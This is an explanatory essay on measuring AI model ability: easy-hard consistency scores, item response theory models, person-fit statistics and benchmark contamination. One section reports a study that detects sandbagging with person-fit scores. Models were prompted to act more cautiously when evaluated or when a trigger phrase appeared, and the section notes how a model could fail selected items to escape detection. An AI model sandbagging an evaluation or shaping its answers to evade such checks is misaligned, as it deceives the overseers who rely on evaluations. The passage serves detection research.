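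where the sums run over all the pairs. The score is an average of the model's success on the easy questions that gives more weight to pairs whose hard question the model usually solves. It estimates the chance that a model which has just solved a hard question will also solve its easier twin.

Suppose a model is given two pairs of questions. It solves the easy questions with probabilities 1.0 and 0.6, and their hard twins with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Its average on the easy questions is 0.8, but its consistency score is (1.0 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.96. If the two hard questions swap probabilities, the averages stay the same but the score falls to (1.0 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) / 1.0 = 0.64. The useful measure is therefore the difference between the consistency score and the model's ordinary accuracy on easy questions. If the difference is zero, knowing that the model solved a hard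 question doesn't help predict whether it will solve the easy twin.

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score of the 19 models, 92.2%. Its results by subject, restated as failure rates, were:

| Subject | Fails an easy question | Fails an easy question after solving its harder twin |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Following instructions | 15.8% | 8.2% |
| Mathematics | 3.8% | 3.2% |

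In mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo answered 96.2% of all the easy questions correctly. Its consistency score, the probability that it would solve an easy question given that it had solved the harder twin, was 96.8%. Its success on the harder twin therefore gave an evaluator almost no new information about the easier question. This was partly because its accuracy was already close to the maximum. But its failure rate was only about a sixth lower when it had solved the twin, whereas in following instructions it was nearly half lower. Success on the harder twin was more informative about weaker models. Llama 2 7B solved 34.3% of the easy mathematics questions overall, and its consistency score was 57.9%.

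All 19 models did better on the easy questions than on the hard ones in every subject, so on average the questions nested inside the hard ones were also easier for the models. In some pairs, a model still solved the hard question and failed the easy one, and changing the difficulty scale can't remove those reversals. An evaluator who accepts that the model used the easy question's steps to solve the hard one has to give up claim 3 and look for something that kept the model from solving the easy one. Yang and colleagues found cases where GPT-4 misread the easy question or was distracted by unnecessary information.

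The evaluator could still reject claim 1 and suppose the model reached the hard answer without those steps. The annotators judged which steps a question needs by how a person would solve it, but a model could take another route or recall a similar problem. Yang and colleagues say people would in theory have a consistency score of 100%, leaving carelessness aside. Carelessness is a common reason people fail easy questions, so this is a poor baseline for judging how unusual the models are. Giving people the same pairs of questions would provide a fairer one.

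The models tested date from early 2024 or earlier. Repeating the study with current models would require harder pairs, at least in mathematics, where GPT-4 Turbo had little room to improve.

### Why people expect the human order

People often decide what to use a model for after seeing only a few of its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from these answers. Survey participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues call the rule that leads from the observed answer to the new estimate the "human generalization function".

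They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including school and university subjects, law, and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and collected more judgements on those.

The trained model could also predict people's reactions to new pairs. On average, it gave a 46% probability that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% probability after a right one. Its predictions for individual pairs often followed the human order of difficulty. People are unlikely to change their minds about whether a model can answer a complex chemistry question after it answers a basic question about colours correctly, but they are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong.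 Someone who believed claim 2 would reason this way, since failing the easy question would then be evidence that the model would fail the hard one, while passing it would prove little.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this explanation more directly in *Human Learning about AI* (2024). They argue that people expect AI to find the same tasks easy or hard as humans do, so they infer a great deal about a system's overall performance when it fails a task people find easy or succeeds at one they find hard. In their laboratory experiments, this assumption distorted participants' beliefs and could lead them to make poor choices about when to use an AI. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, users lost trust when its unhelpful answers were unlike those they would expect from a person, although those answers revealed no more about its quality than other unhelpful answers did.

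When people expect a model to find the same problems hard that they do, a more capable model can be less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. If users see the second model solve a multivariable problem and then trust it with equal numbers of problems in all three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong. Users who see that the first model can do only arithmetic will use it only for that, and it will make no mistakes.

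Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing the models' answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. For users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For users who required 99% confidence, it came last with 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca came first with 0.392. That difference is small and depends on simulated beliefs rather than people's real decisions. Survey respondents also saw only one answer at a time, whereas people who use a model every day may learn its weaknesses. The stronger result is that people draw conclusions from a model's answers in predictable ways that the model's abilities don't always justify.

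### Measuring difficulty without test-takers

Another limitation of ordering items by people's or models' test results is that those results can't show how difficult an item is if everyone who tried it failed. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposes a way to calculate an item's difficulty before anyone takes the test.

The items are sequences to continue. A test-taker who sees "William I, William II, Henry I" should work out that these are the kings and queens of England and give the next ones. Hernández-Orallo measures how much help a fixed "reference" model needs to continue the sequence correctly. The help is a hint in ordinary language, such as the name of the pattern. The difficulty is

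Kt = min [cost of the hint + log₂(number of tokens processed)],

where the minimum is over all hints that work. The cost of a hint is −log₂ of the probability that the reference model gives to that wording after seeing the sequence. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits. If the reference model then processes 4,096 tokens to reach the answer, this adds 12 bits, for a total of 22. A sequence that it can continue without a hint costs only the bits for the tokens.

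The formula adapts a measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in 1973. Someone who searched for the pattern by trying likely hints first would need roughly 2^b attempts, where b is the hint's size in bits, and each attempt would take one step per token. The formula is the base-2 logarithm of the total number of steps, so each extra bit of difficulty doubles the work of the search.

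Hernández-Orallo generated 151 sequences and discarded those that were faulty, that had more than one reasonable continuation, or that the reference model couldn't continue even with a hint. 51 remained when the reference was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. Twelve other models took the test, and the correlation between an item's difficulty in bits and their success on it was −0.79. This is considerably stronger than the correlations between human and model difficulty on the exams and word puzzles. Some of the correlation comes from simpler features of the items, since the number of bits needed to encode the visible part of the sequence alone gave −0.68.

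The difficulties reached 380 bits. The fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, fell below one third at 190 bits, so the scale extended well into the range where even that model usually failed. The small reference model could rate these items because it had hints that the test-takers did not. The ratings are upper bounds because shorter hints might exist.

The calculation depends on the reference model, though it needs no population of test-takers. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, could certify only 32 items and gave many of them higher difficulties than Qwen3-14B did. Both models were trained on human writing, so a pattern that is familiar in English-language culture takes few bits to describe and an unfamiliar one takes more. A Guttman error on this scale means that the tested model failed an item that was easy to describe to Qwen3-14B and passed one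 that was harder to describe. It doesn't establish that the two items require the same ability, or that the solution to one contains the solution to the other.

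## Latent ability: what item response theory infers from a mixed result

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that use a table of who passed which item to estimate item difficulty and test-taker ability together. Each item's difficulty and each test-taker's latent ability, written θ, are on the same scale. IRT comes from clinical and educational testing, and researchers now use it to analyse and shorten AI benchmarks.

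An evaluator can therefore calculate whether the two invented models, A (11100) and B (00111), are equally able. IRT has several versions, which give roughly similar estimates for A, but their estimates for B range from the bottom of the scale to the top, depending on what the evaluator assumes about the items, guesses and slips.

### When only the total counts

The simplest version is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter or 1PL model. In it, the chance of passing an item depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty:

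P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and b is the difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. The chance is 73% for an item one unit easier and 27% for one a unit harder. The units are called logits, because the formula makes the logarithm of the odds of passing, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal to θ − b.

Suppose the five items on A and B's test have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The usual estimate of θ is the value that makes the observed response pattern most probable. A pattern's probability is the product of the probabilities of its passes and failures. In the Rasch model, this product is highest where the expected number of passes equals the actual number:

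P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + P₅ = 3

At θ = 0.59, the five chances of passing are 0.93, 0.83, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.20, which add up to 3. The equation depends on how many items were passed, not on which ones, so A and B both get an estimate of 0.59. B passed harder items than A but also failed easier ones, and in the Rasch model the extra credit for the hard passes exactly cancels the extra penalty for the easy failures.

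A test-taker with an ability of 0.59 would produce A's pattern 24% of the time and B's 0.06% of the time, so A's is e^6, or about 403, times as probable. The exponent is the total difficulty of the items B passed (0 + 1 + 2 = 3) minus that of the items A passed (−2 − 1 + 0 = −3). It doesn't depend on ability, so the ratio is the same for weak and strong test-takers. B's pattern is surprising compared with A's, but no more so from a strong test-taker than from a weak one, so it gives no reason to move the ability estimate up or down.

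The estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on only five items. Its standard error is about 1.1 logits, which gives a rough 95% interval from −1.6 to 2.7 for either model.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows that people who rank AI models by total score rely on the Rasch model, though many have never heard of it. Such a ranking loses nothing only if the total contains everything the answers reveal about ability. Suppose two test-takers give the same answers, except that one passes item j and fails item k, while the other does the reverse. Their totals are equal, so if the total contains all the information about ability, the ratio of the two patterns' probabilities must be the same at every level of ability. That ratio is the odds of passing j divided by the odds of passing k, so the log odds of any two items must differ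 by the same amount at every level of ability. Items with this property follow the Rasch formula.

### When some items count for more

Real items differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The two-parameter model (2PL) gives each item a discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The best estimate of θ is now the value at which the expected score equals the actual score, with each item weighted by its discrimination. If every item has a discrimination of 1, this is the Rasch estimate. Difficulty itself still adds no weight, so a pass on a hard item counts for more than a pass on an easy one only if the hard item discriminates better.

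Either A or B can get the higher ability estimate, depending on the items' discriminations. If items 1 and 2 have a discrimination of 1.5, item 3 has 1, and items 4 and 5 have 0.5, the discriminations of the items passed add up to 4 for A and 2 for B. The estimates are then 0.82 for A and −1.39 for B. If the easy and hard items swap discriminations, the estimates are 0.52 for A and 2.29 for B.

The 2PL also affects claim 2, that whoever can do the hard items can do the easy ones. Testing specialists call a weaker form of this claim invariant item ordering. It means that the items have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker, so nobody is more likely to pass the harder of two items than the easier one. The Rasch model guarantees this because its curves of success against ability all have the same shape and never cross. *A Psychometric Analysis of Raven’s Colored Progressive Matrices*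 points out that the 2PL allows them to cross.

For example, suppose an easier item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and a harder one has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. Their curves cross at θ = 1.33. A test-taker with an ability of 3 passes the easier item 82% of the time and the harder one 98%. For this test-taker, failing the easier item and passing the harder one is about 12 times as likely as the reverse. This Guttman error needs no special explanation, because test-takers with an ability above 1.33 are more likely to pass the harder item than the easier one.

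### Guesses and slips

Both formulas so far assume that a weak enough test-taker almost never passes an item and a strong enough one almost never fails it. The four-parameter model (4PL) relaxes this. Meng, Xu and colleagues, in *Marginalized Maximum a Posteriori Estimation for the 4-Parameter Logistic Model*, derive it by separating being able to answer from answering correctly. A test-taker is capable of answering the item with the 2PL probability, σ(a(θ − b)). A capable test-taker passes with probability d, which is below 1 because of slips. A test-taker who isn't capable passes with probability c, by guessing. Adding the two routes to a pass gives

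P = d σ(a(θ − b)) + c [1 − σ(a(θ − b))] = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

The parameter c is the lower limit on the probability of a correct answer, set by guessing, and d is the upper limit, set by slips. The three-parameter model (3PL) allows for guessing but not slips, so d = 1.

Suppose the items are multiple-choice questions with four options, which gives a floor of 0.25, and there are no slips. A's estimate falls from 0.59 to 0.30, because one of its passes may have been a guess. B's estimate falls without limit, because lowering θ always makes its pattern more probable. A lower ability makes the hard passes slightly less probable but the easy failures much more probable. With no ability at all, B would have guessed three items correctly and two incorrectly, which has a probability of 0.25³ × 0.75² = 0.0088.

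Now suppose that nobody guesses, but even the best test-takers slip on 5% of items, so the ceiling is 0.95. A's estimate is 0.65. If B is extremely able, the probability that it slipped twice and got the other three items right is 0.05² × 0.95³ = 0.0021. This is lower than the figure for guessing, but a test-taker without the ability to solve the hard items, who can no longer pass them by guessing, is even less likely to produce B's pattern. The probability of that pattern keeps rising as θ rises, so B's most likely ability is the highest possible one.

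| Assumptions | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2PL, easy items discriminate more | 0.82 | −1.39 |
| 2PL, hard items discriminate more | 0.52 | 2.29 |
| Guessing floor of 0.25, no slips | 0.30 | Falls without limit |
| Slip ceiling of 0.95, no guessing | 0.65 | Rises without limit |

Researchers usually avoid infinite estimates by adding a prior, an assumption made before seeing the answers about how common each level of ability is. With a standard normal prior, which puts about two thirds of test-takers between −1 and 1, B's estimate is about −0.6 with the guessing floor and 0.6 with the slip ceiling. The prior keeps the estimates moderate, but whether B is below or above average still depends on the assumption about guesses and slips.

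Allowing for both guesses and slips doesn't solve the problem. With a guessing floor of 0.25 and a slip rate of 10%, guessing is the better explanation and B's most likely ability is at the bottom of the scale. If the slip rate is 12% instead, B's most likely ability is at the top. Few evaluators could say with confidence which rate is right for an AI model.

The format of the test can justify some of these assumptions. A floor of 0.25 is reasonable for four-option questions but far too high for a problem whose answer is a long number. If B's hard items had long numerical answers, chance would be a poor explanation for its three passes, though B could still have memorised the answers.

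### Why testers added the ceiling

Barton and Lord (1981) proposed the ceiling in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model* to address a problem very like B's. According to Meng and colleagues, Barton and Lord wanted to represent the chance that a high-ability student misses an easy item. Such a miss greatly lowers the student's ability estimate under the 3PL, because the model allows for lucky guesses but not for careless errors.

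*The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Dai and Deng, 2021) shows how much failing one easy item can lower an ability estimate. It uses a hypothetical ten-item test with difficulties from −4 to 4. One student passes the five easiest items and fails the rest. Another has the same results but also fails the easiest item. That extra failure lowers the estimate by 0.82 logits under the 2PL and by 1.42 under a 3PL with a floor of 0.20, but by only 0.06 when a ceiling of 0.95 is added.

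The ceiling doesn't offset every failure, however. With the same floor and ceiling, a student who misses the third-easiest item gets −1.82, compared with −0.19 for the student who missed the easiest. Failure on an item that is only fairly easy is more plausibly due to a lack of ability, so it lowers the estimate more.

Barton and Lord tested their ceiling on four sets of real exam results. They used one ceiling for all the items and set its value themselves instead of estimating it from the answers. It improved the fit in only two sets and generally left the students' ability estimates unchanged. Jian and colleagues report that the ceilings were 0.99 and 0.98. Ceilings that high allow for very few slips. Even B gets a finite estimate, 0.84, with a ceiling of 0.99 and no guessing. Jian and colleagues also report that researchers did little with the 4PL for about 25 years after Barton and Lord's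 study.

Later work found the ceiling more useful. In *Estimation of a four-parameter item response theory model*, Loken and Rulison simulated answers that included both guesses and slips, then estimated abilities with the 4PL and simpler formulas. The estimates correlated almost perfectly, but the simpler formulas gave less trustworthy margins of error for very strong and very weak test-takers. The choice of formula therefore matters little for ranking most students, but much more for assessing an unusual test-taker or one at the top of the scale. Evaluators of the strongest AI models often face both.

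In an AI benchmark, a low ceiling may reflect a fault in the item. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted the 4PL to 19,164 items and looked for those on which even strong models rarely gave the reference answer. Such an item may be ambiguous, too hard for every model in the study, or have the wrong answer in the key. The 2PL and 3PL have no adjustable ceiling, so they represent the same pattern as unusual difficulty or discrimination, which conceals the fault. If the answer key for item 1 on B's test were wrong, B's answer could be correct despite being marked as a failure.

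### What changes when the test-takers are AI models

All these formulas rest on four assumptions. A single ability explains the results (one dimension). More of that ability never lowers the chance of passing an item (monotonicity). Among test-takers of equal ability, those who pass one item are no more or less likely to pass another (local independence). An item's difficulty and other parameters are the same for every group of test-takers (invariance).

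In human testing, specialists check these assumptions on large samples, often thousands of people. Benchmarks have thousands of items but at most a few hundred models to test. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add another test-taker. The available models are also not a random sample, and many are related because developers build new versions from old ones.

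Even models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* gave five models 100 questions in two languages, and only 23 of the 1,000 answers were wrong. Five questions had two or more errors each, and on each of these, every model that was wrong chose the same wrong option. On one, they named chromosome 22 as the smallest human chromosome, when it is 21. Five questions is a small sample, but the shared errors give some reason to doubt that the models provide independent evidence of how hard an item is. They also make a guessing floor of 0.25 questionable, because models that guessed at random would have spread their errors over several options.

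Evidence that a single ability explains models' results is mixed. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, state that the assumptions of one dimension and monotonicity generally hold for language model benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found otherwise for eight safety benchmarks, where one factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a single "safety" scale containing both kinds of item would violate monotonicity too. If AI models have several partly separate abilities, a single θ for B averages over the differences the evaluator wants to understand.

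Invariance is the easiest assumption to test directly, because researchers can give the same models the same items in different languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tests about 100 models on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and on 400 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, in seven. Most items are harder for the models in Swahili than in English, so a simple comparison would mainly show that the models know less Swahili. The researchers therefore used the items whose difficulty rank was most stable across languages to line up the two languages' scales, then checked whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than expected.

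On average, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The mean shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 logits respectively. If an item became 1.14 logits harder, a model with an even chance of solving it would drop to a 24% chance. The items on A and B's test are one logit apart, so a shift of that size could reverse the order of two neighbouring items and turn an expected pattern into a Guttman error. The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and stronger ones may handle translated items better.

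Discrimination was much less stable across languages than difficulty. Between pairs of languages, the items' difficulty ranks correlated at about 0.5 on average, and their discrimination ranks at only about 0.1. This weakens any conclusion about B drawn from the 2PL, which separates A from B by discrimination alone. An evaluator could rate B above A on the English version of a test and below A on the Swahili version only because the weights had changed.

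Estimated ability also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public leaderboards that obtain and record answers differently, and found that estimated ability differed systematically between the two. They therefore define ability as performance on a particular benchmark under a particular procedure, and warn against reading it as general reasoning competence.

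### Which formula fits AI results

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made the largest comparison, fitting all four formulas to results from up to 192 models on each of the eight safety benchmarks. They preferred the 2PL. On every benchmark, a standard significance test rejected the Rasch model's assumption that all items have equal discrimination, and the estimated discriminations differed by roughly a factor of ten. However, the Rasch model scored better on seven of the eight benchmarks under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, since the 2PL needs a discrimination for each of hundreds of items.

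They found little support for a guessing floor except on HarmBench, where they suspect that a lenient automatic judge let some failures through. They never preferred the 4PL, which adds a slip ceiling. But on several benchmarks the 4PL fit the data less well than the 3PL. Because the 4PL includes the 3PL as a special case, this means the software hadn't found the best solution. About 170 response patterns were too few to estimate as many as 5,000 parameters. The comparison therefore shows that these data can't support a slip ceiling for every item, but it doesn't rule out that models slip.

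Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that the 4PL worked best when they used neural networks to estimate the parameters of 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. With the 4PL, their method predicted 80.0% of the pass or fail results correctly. A rival neural method that extends the one-parameter model predicted 79.7%, so the additional parameters contributed little to accuracy. The study also had only 12 models, so each item's four parameters rest on at most 12 answers. The estimates stayed fairly stable when they were refitted on subsets of the items, but the 12 models were the same each time, so this doesn't show that other models would give similar values.

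Neither study can settle what to conclude about B. B's estimate depends most on the floor and the ceiling, and current collections of AI results are too small to estimate those well. For now, the evaluator has to justify the floor and ceiling with other evidence, such as the format of the questions or repeated attempts at the same item.

### How unusual a pattern is

Wright (1995), in *A Critique of 3-PL IRT Estimation*, objected to including guessing in the formula at all. If testers keep to the Rasch model, a lucky guess stands out as a response that doesn't fit, and they can investigate it. The 3PL absorbs the guess into the item's parameters, so it no longer stands out. On this view, testers should measure how badly B's pattern fits and then find out why, instead of choosing a formula that makes it fit.

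Person fit is how probable a test-taker's response pattern is, given the ability estimated for it. The simplest measure is the number of Guttman errors, which is 0 for A and 6 for B. This treats all errors alike, whether the two items are almost equally difficult or far apart. A common alternative, l_z, takes the distances into account:

l_z = (ln L − expected ln L) / standard deviation of ln L

where L is the probability of the observed pattern at the estimated ability. The expected value and standard deviation are those for a test-taker of that ability who behaves as the formula predicts. A value near 0 is typical, and a large negative value means that the pattern is much less probable than usual.

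Under the Rasch model, ln L is −1.43 for A and −7.43 for B. Its expected value is −2.53 and its standard deviation is 1.11, so l_z is about 1.0 for A and −4.4 for B. A's l_z is positive because its pattern is the most probable one with three passes.

Five items are too few to take −4.4 literally. If l_z followed a normal distribution, a value that low would occur about once in 200,000 tests. But the Rasch model gives exact probabilities for the ten possible patterns with three passes, and about one in 720 test-takers who score 3 would produce B's pattern. That is still rare enough to deserve attention, but the normal distribution makes it seem several hundred times rarer than it is.

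The value of l_z also depends on the formula, much as Wright feared. With a guessing floor of 0.25 and an ability at the bottom of the scale, B's l_z is only −1.8. About one pure guesser in ten gets at least three of five such questions right, so the formula that explains B's result by guessing also makes that result look much less unusual.

### Using person fit to catch changed behaviour

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether l_z could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. The items came from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and a refusal counted as a pass. Ability therefore meant a tendency to refuse, and an easy item was a request that most models refuse. Unlike in ordinary sandbagging, a model misleading the evaluator would raise its score, by behaving more safely than usual.

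The researchers produced this behaviour with a system prompt, an instruction given before the test, which told the model that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. One version was a plain instruction, another gave the model a persona, and a third offered an incentive. Each applied either to every item, only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers then calculated l_z from the 196 items without using information about which models had received the prompt.

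To choose a cut-off, they looked at 171 models without the prompt and took the value below which 10% of them fell, −0.87. In a normal distribution the 10% point would be −1.28, so the usual statistical tables would have set the wrong threshold. With this cut-off, l_z flagged the following shares of the models that had received the prompt:

| Where the model was more cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive |
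|---|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category only | 91% | 100% | 80% |
| Items with the trigger phrase | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Every item | 18% | 20% | 70% |

Each figure comes from only 10 or 11 runs, so the differences between neighbouring percentages mean little. The contrast between selective and uniform caution is much larger, because a model that becomes more cautious on only some items refuses requests that few models refuse while answering others that most models refuse, which is an improbable combination. If it becomes more cautious on every item, it looks like a different, more cautious model. Similarly, a model that could pass four of the items on A and B's test but deliberately failed all except the two easiest would show the pattern 11000, which has no Guttman errors and would not look suspicious in a check of fit.

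Uniform sandbagging did change the estimated ability, by a median of 1.69 logits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught 84% of these cases by comparing the result of a 40-item test with an earlier estimate of the model's ability. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs in each of the three groups. But the comparison requires an earlier result obtained without sandbagging, which an evaluator of a new model may not have.

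These results may not carry over to tests of skill, where a sandbagging model could choose which items to fail. The researchers also used models that followed a prompt, and note that a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch. Such a model could fail only the hardest items it can pass, which would produce a pattern like A's.

Even a detector this good raises many false alarms if sandbagging is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models sandbag selectively and l_z flags 9 of them. At a 10% false-positive rate, it also flags 99 of the other 990, so only one flagged model in 12 is sandbagging. The other 11 might include models that had bad luck, saw the hard items during training, or had their answers marked wrongly by the scoring software. An honest model's answers could also look improbable if the item difficulties were estimated from a very different group of models.

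The researchers in the experiment knew why the patterns were unusual because they had written the prompts, but B's evaluator has only the pattern. A low l_z is a good reason to distrust the estimate of 0.59 for B and look for a cause, but it is equally compatible with B having guessed the hard items and with B having deliberately failed the easy ones.

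## Hard successes that may not show the ability: memorised items, guesses and shortcuts

Claim 1, that Model B's passes on hard items show the ability those items require, is false if B memorised the answers, guessed them or used a shortcut.

### How contamination changes a response pattern

Solutions to well-known hard problems appear on many websites, and developers train models on text from those sites. A model can therefore reproduce a published solution to an olympiad problem and still fail an easy question written last week.

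Easy items also leak. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, found many exam questions online in flashcards and on tutoring sites.

Suppose a model passes 90% of easy items and 10% of hard ones when it has not seen them in training. If half the items of each kind in a test were in its training data, and it always passes those, it will score 95% on the easy items and 55% on the hard ones. Contamination is equally common in both groups, but it adds 45 points to the hard score and only 5 to the easy one, because the model would have passed most of the easy items anyway.

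In this example, the chance that the model fails a randomly chosen easy item and passes a randomly chosen hard one rises from 1% to about 2.8%. If only the easy items had leaked, that chance would have fallen to 0.5%. Contamination can therefore create or remove Guttman errors. These errors also occur without contamination, so B's pattern doesn't prove that B saw the hard items.

### Comparing old items with new ones

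One way to look for contamination is to write new items that closely match the old ones. GSM1k did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reports that the two sets were matched on how many people solve the problems, how many steps a solution takes and how large the answers are. Some families of models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little difference.

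A lower score on the new set is evidence of contamination only if the two sets are closely matched in difficulty. If the new problems are harder in some way that nobody measured, even a model that never saw the old ones will do worse on the new ones.

Equal scores on an old test and a closely matched new one don't rule out contamination either. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained open models on reworded test items with the same content. The models improved on items from the same benchmark that they had not trained on, but not on related benchmarks. A model trained this way could therefore do equally well on both tests without being much better at the subject.

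Evaluators can avoid writing a twin by comparing items published before and after a model's training data ends. But newer items also tend to cover different topics. Braun cites research in which a classifier could often tell texts from before and after such a cutoff apart without using the model. A drop in scores on newer items may therefore come from the change in content.

### A contaminated benchmark still in use

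The best recent evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code from before the fix and a description of the bug, and it succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. The original fixes are public.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question three other models for up to 15 turns and draw out what they remembered of the benchmark. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced original fixes or details of the task descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

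GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not mentioned in the task description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. The pass shows knowledge of the project's history but is poor evidence that the model could fix an equally hard bug in an unfamiliar project.

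These examples show that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but not how much this raised their scores. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect. They checked whether a model had trained on a project by giving it the beginnings of distinctive pieces of the project's code and seeing how often it completed them exactly. They then checked whether the fix for each bug was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. If so, they counted the item as contaminated. On open models with known training data, the method ranked a contaminated item above a clean one about 90% of the time.

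The leading entry on the leaderboard used Doubao-Seed, a model from ByteDance. Its results, grouped by the estimated time a person would need for the fix, were:

| Time needed | Solved, all bugs | Solved, clean bugs only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 169 of 194 (87%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 205 of 261 (79%) | 73 of 91 (80%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19 of 42 (45%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
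| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

For all ten leading entries, the success rate on the one-to-four-hour bugs fell by at least a fifth of its original value. Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. That doesn't necessarily follow, because in the invented example above, equal exposure also inflates hard scores more than easy ones. The losses also didn't rise steadily with difficulty, as most entries lost more on the shortest bugs than on those that take 15 to 60 minutes.

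The sample of hard bugs is also small. Doubao-Seed solved 10 of the 17 contaminated bugs and 9 of the 25 clean ones. If exposure made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in the same direction about one time in eight. The other nine entries add little evidence, because they were tested on the same bugs and most used closely related Claude models.

The effect on the total score was much smaller for recent models. GPT-4, from 2023, solved 22.4% of all the bugs and 12.9% of the clean ones. Doubao-Seed, from 2025, solved 78.8% of all the bugs and 74.7% of the clean ones. Most of that drop arose because the clean set had a larger share of long bugs. With the original mix of lengths, its clean score would have been 77.6%. Memorised fixes are therefore unlikely to explain most of what strong models can do on the benchmark.

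But it doesn't fully answer OpenAI's concern. Wu and colleagues looked for fixes in code, so their method would miss what a model learned from discussions or release notes, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 is also newer than any model in their comparison.

A model may fail to fix a bug even if it saw the fix in training. Wu and colleagues examined 30 bugs that none of the ten leading entries solved, although the fixes were probably in the training data. In 16 of them, the main difficulty was finding the faulty code, and one of those 16 needed a change to a single line. All ten entries solved 61 other bugs whose fixes they had probably not seen.

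Evaluators still use the benchmark, but with more caution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" and gives results for 484 of its items. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another coding benchmark, Anthropic looked for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the items it flagged out of its headline scores.

In a similar memory test for multiple-choice questions, researchers hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it. Knowledge of the subject isn't enough to reproduce an examiner's wording of a wrong option, so a correct reconstruction suggests that the model has seen the question. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), tests of this kind flagged an average of 72.5% of the sampled MMLU questions across six leading models.

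That figure includes partial matches, which are weaker evidence. If the visible options are 2, 4 and 8, a model can guess 16 without having seen the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compared newly generated tests with existing ones, and three models from 2026 reconstructed far fewer hidden options from the new tests.

### Signs in the answers and inside the model

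Evaluators can also look for contamination in a table of passes and failures. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for each multiple-choice question in their audit and flagged those that appeared with their answers almost word for word. The flagged questions had a lower average difficulty, −0.312 compared with −0.114 for the rest. Given the discriminations they estimated, a model with an even chance of passing a question of average difficulty from the unflagged group would have about a 56% chance of passing one of average difficulty from the flagged group.

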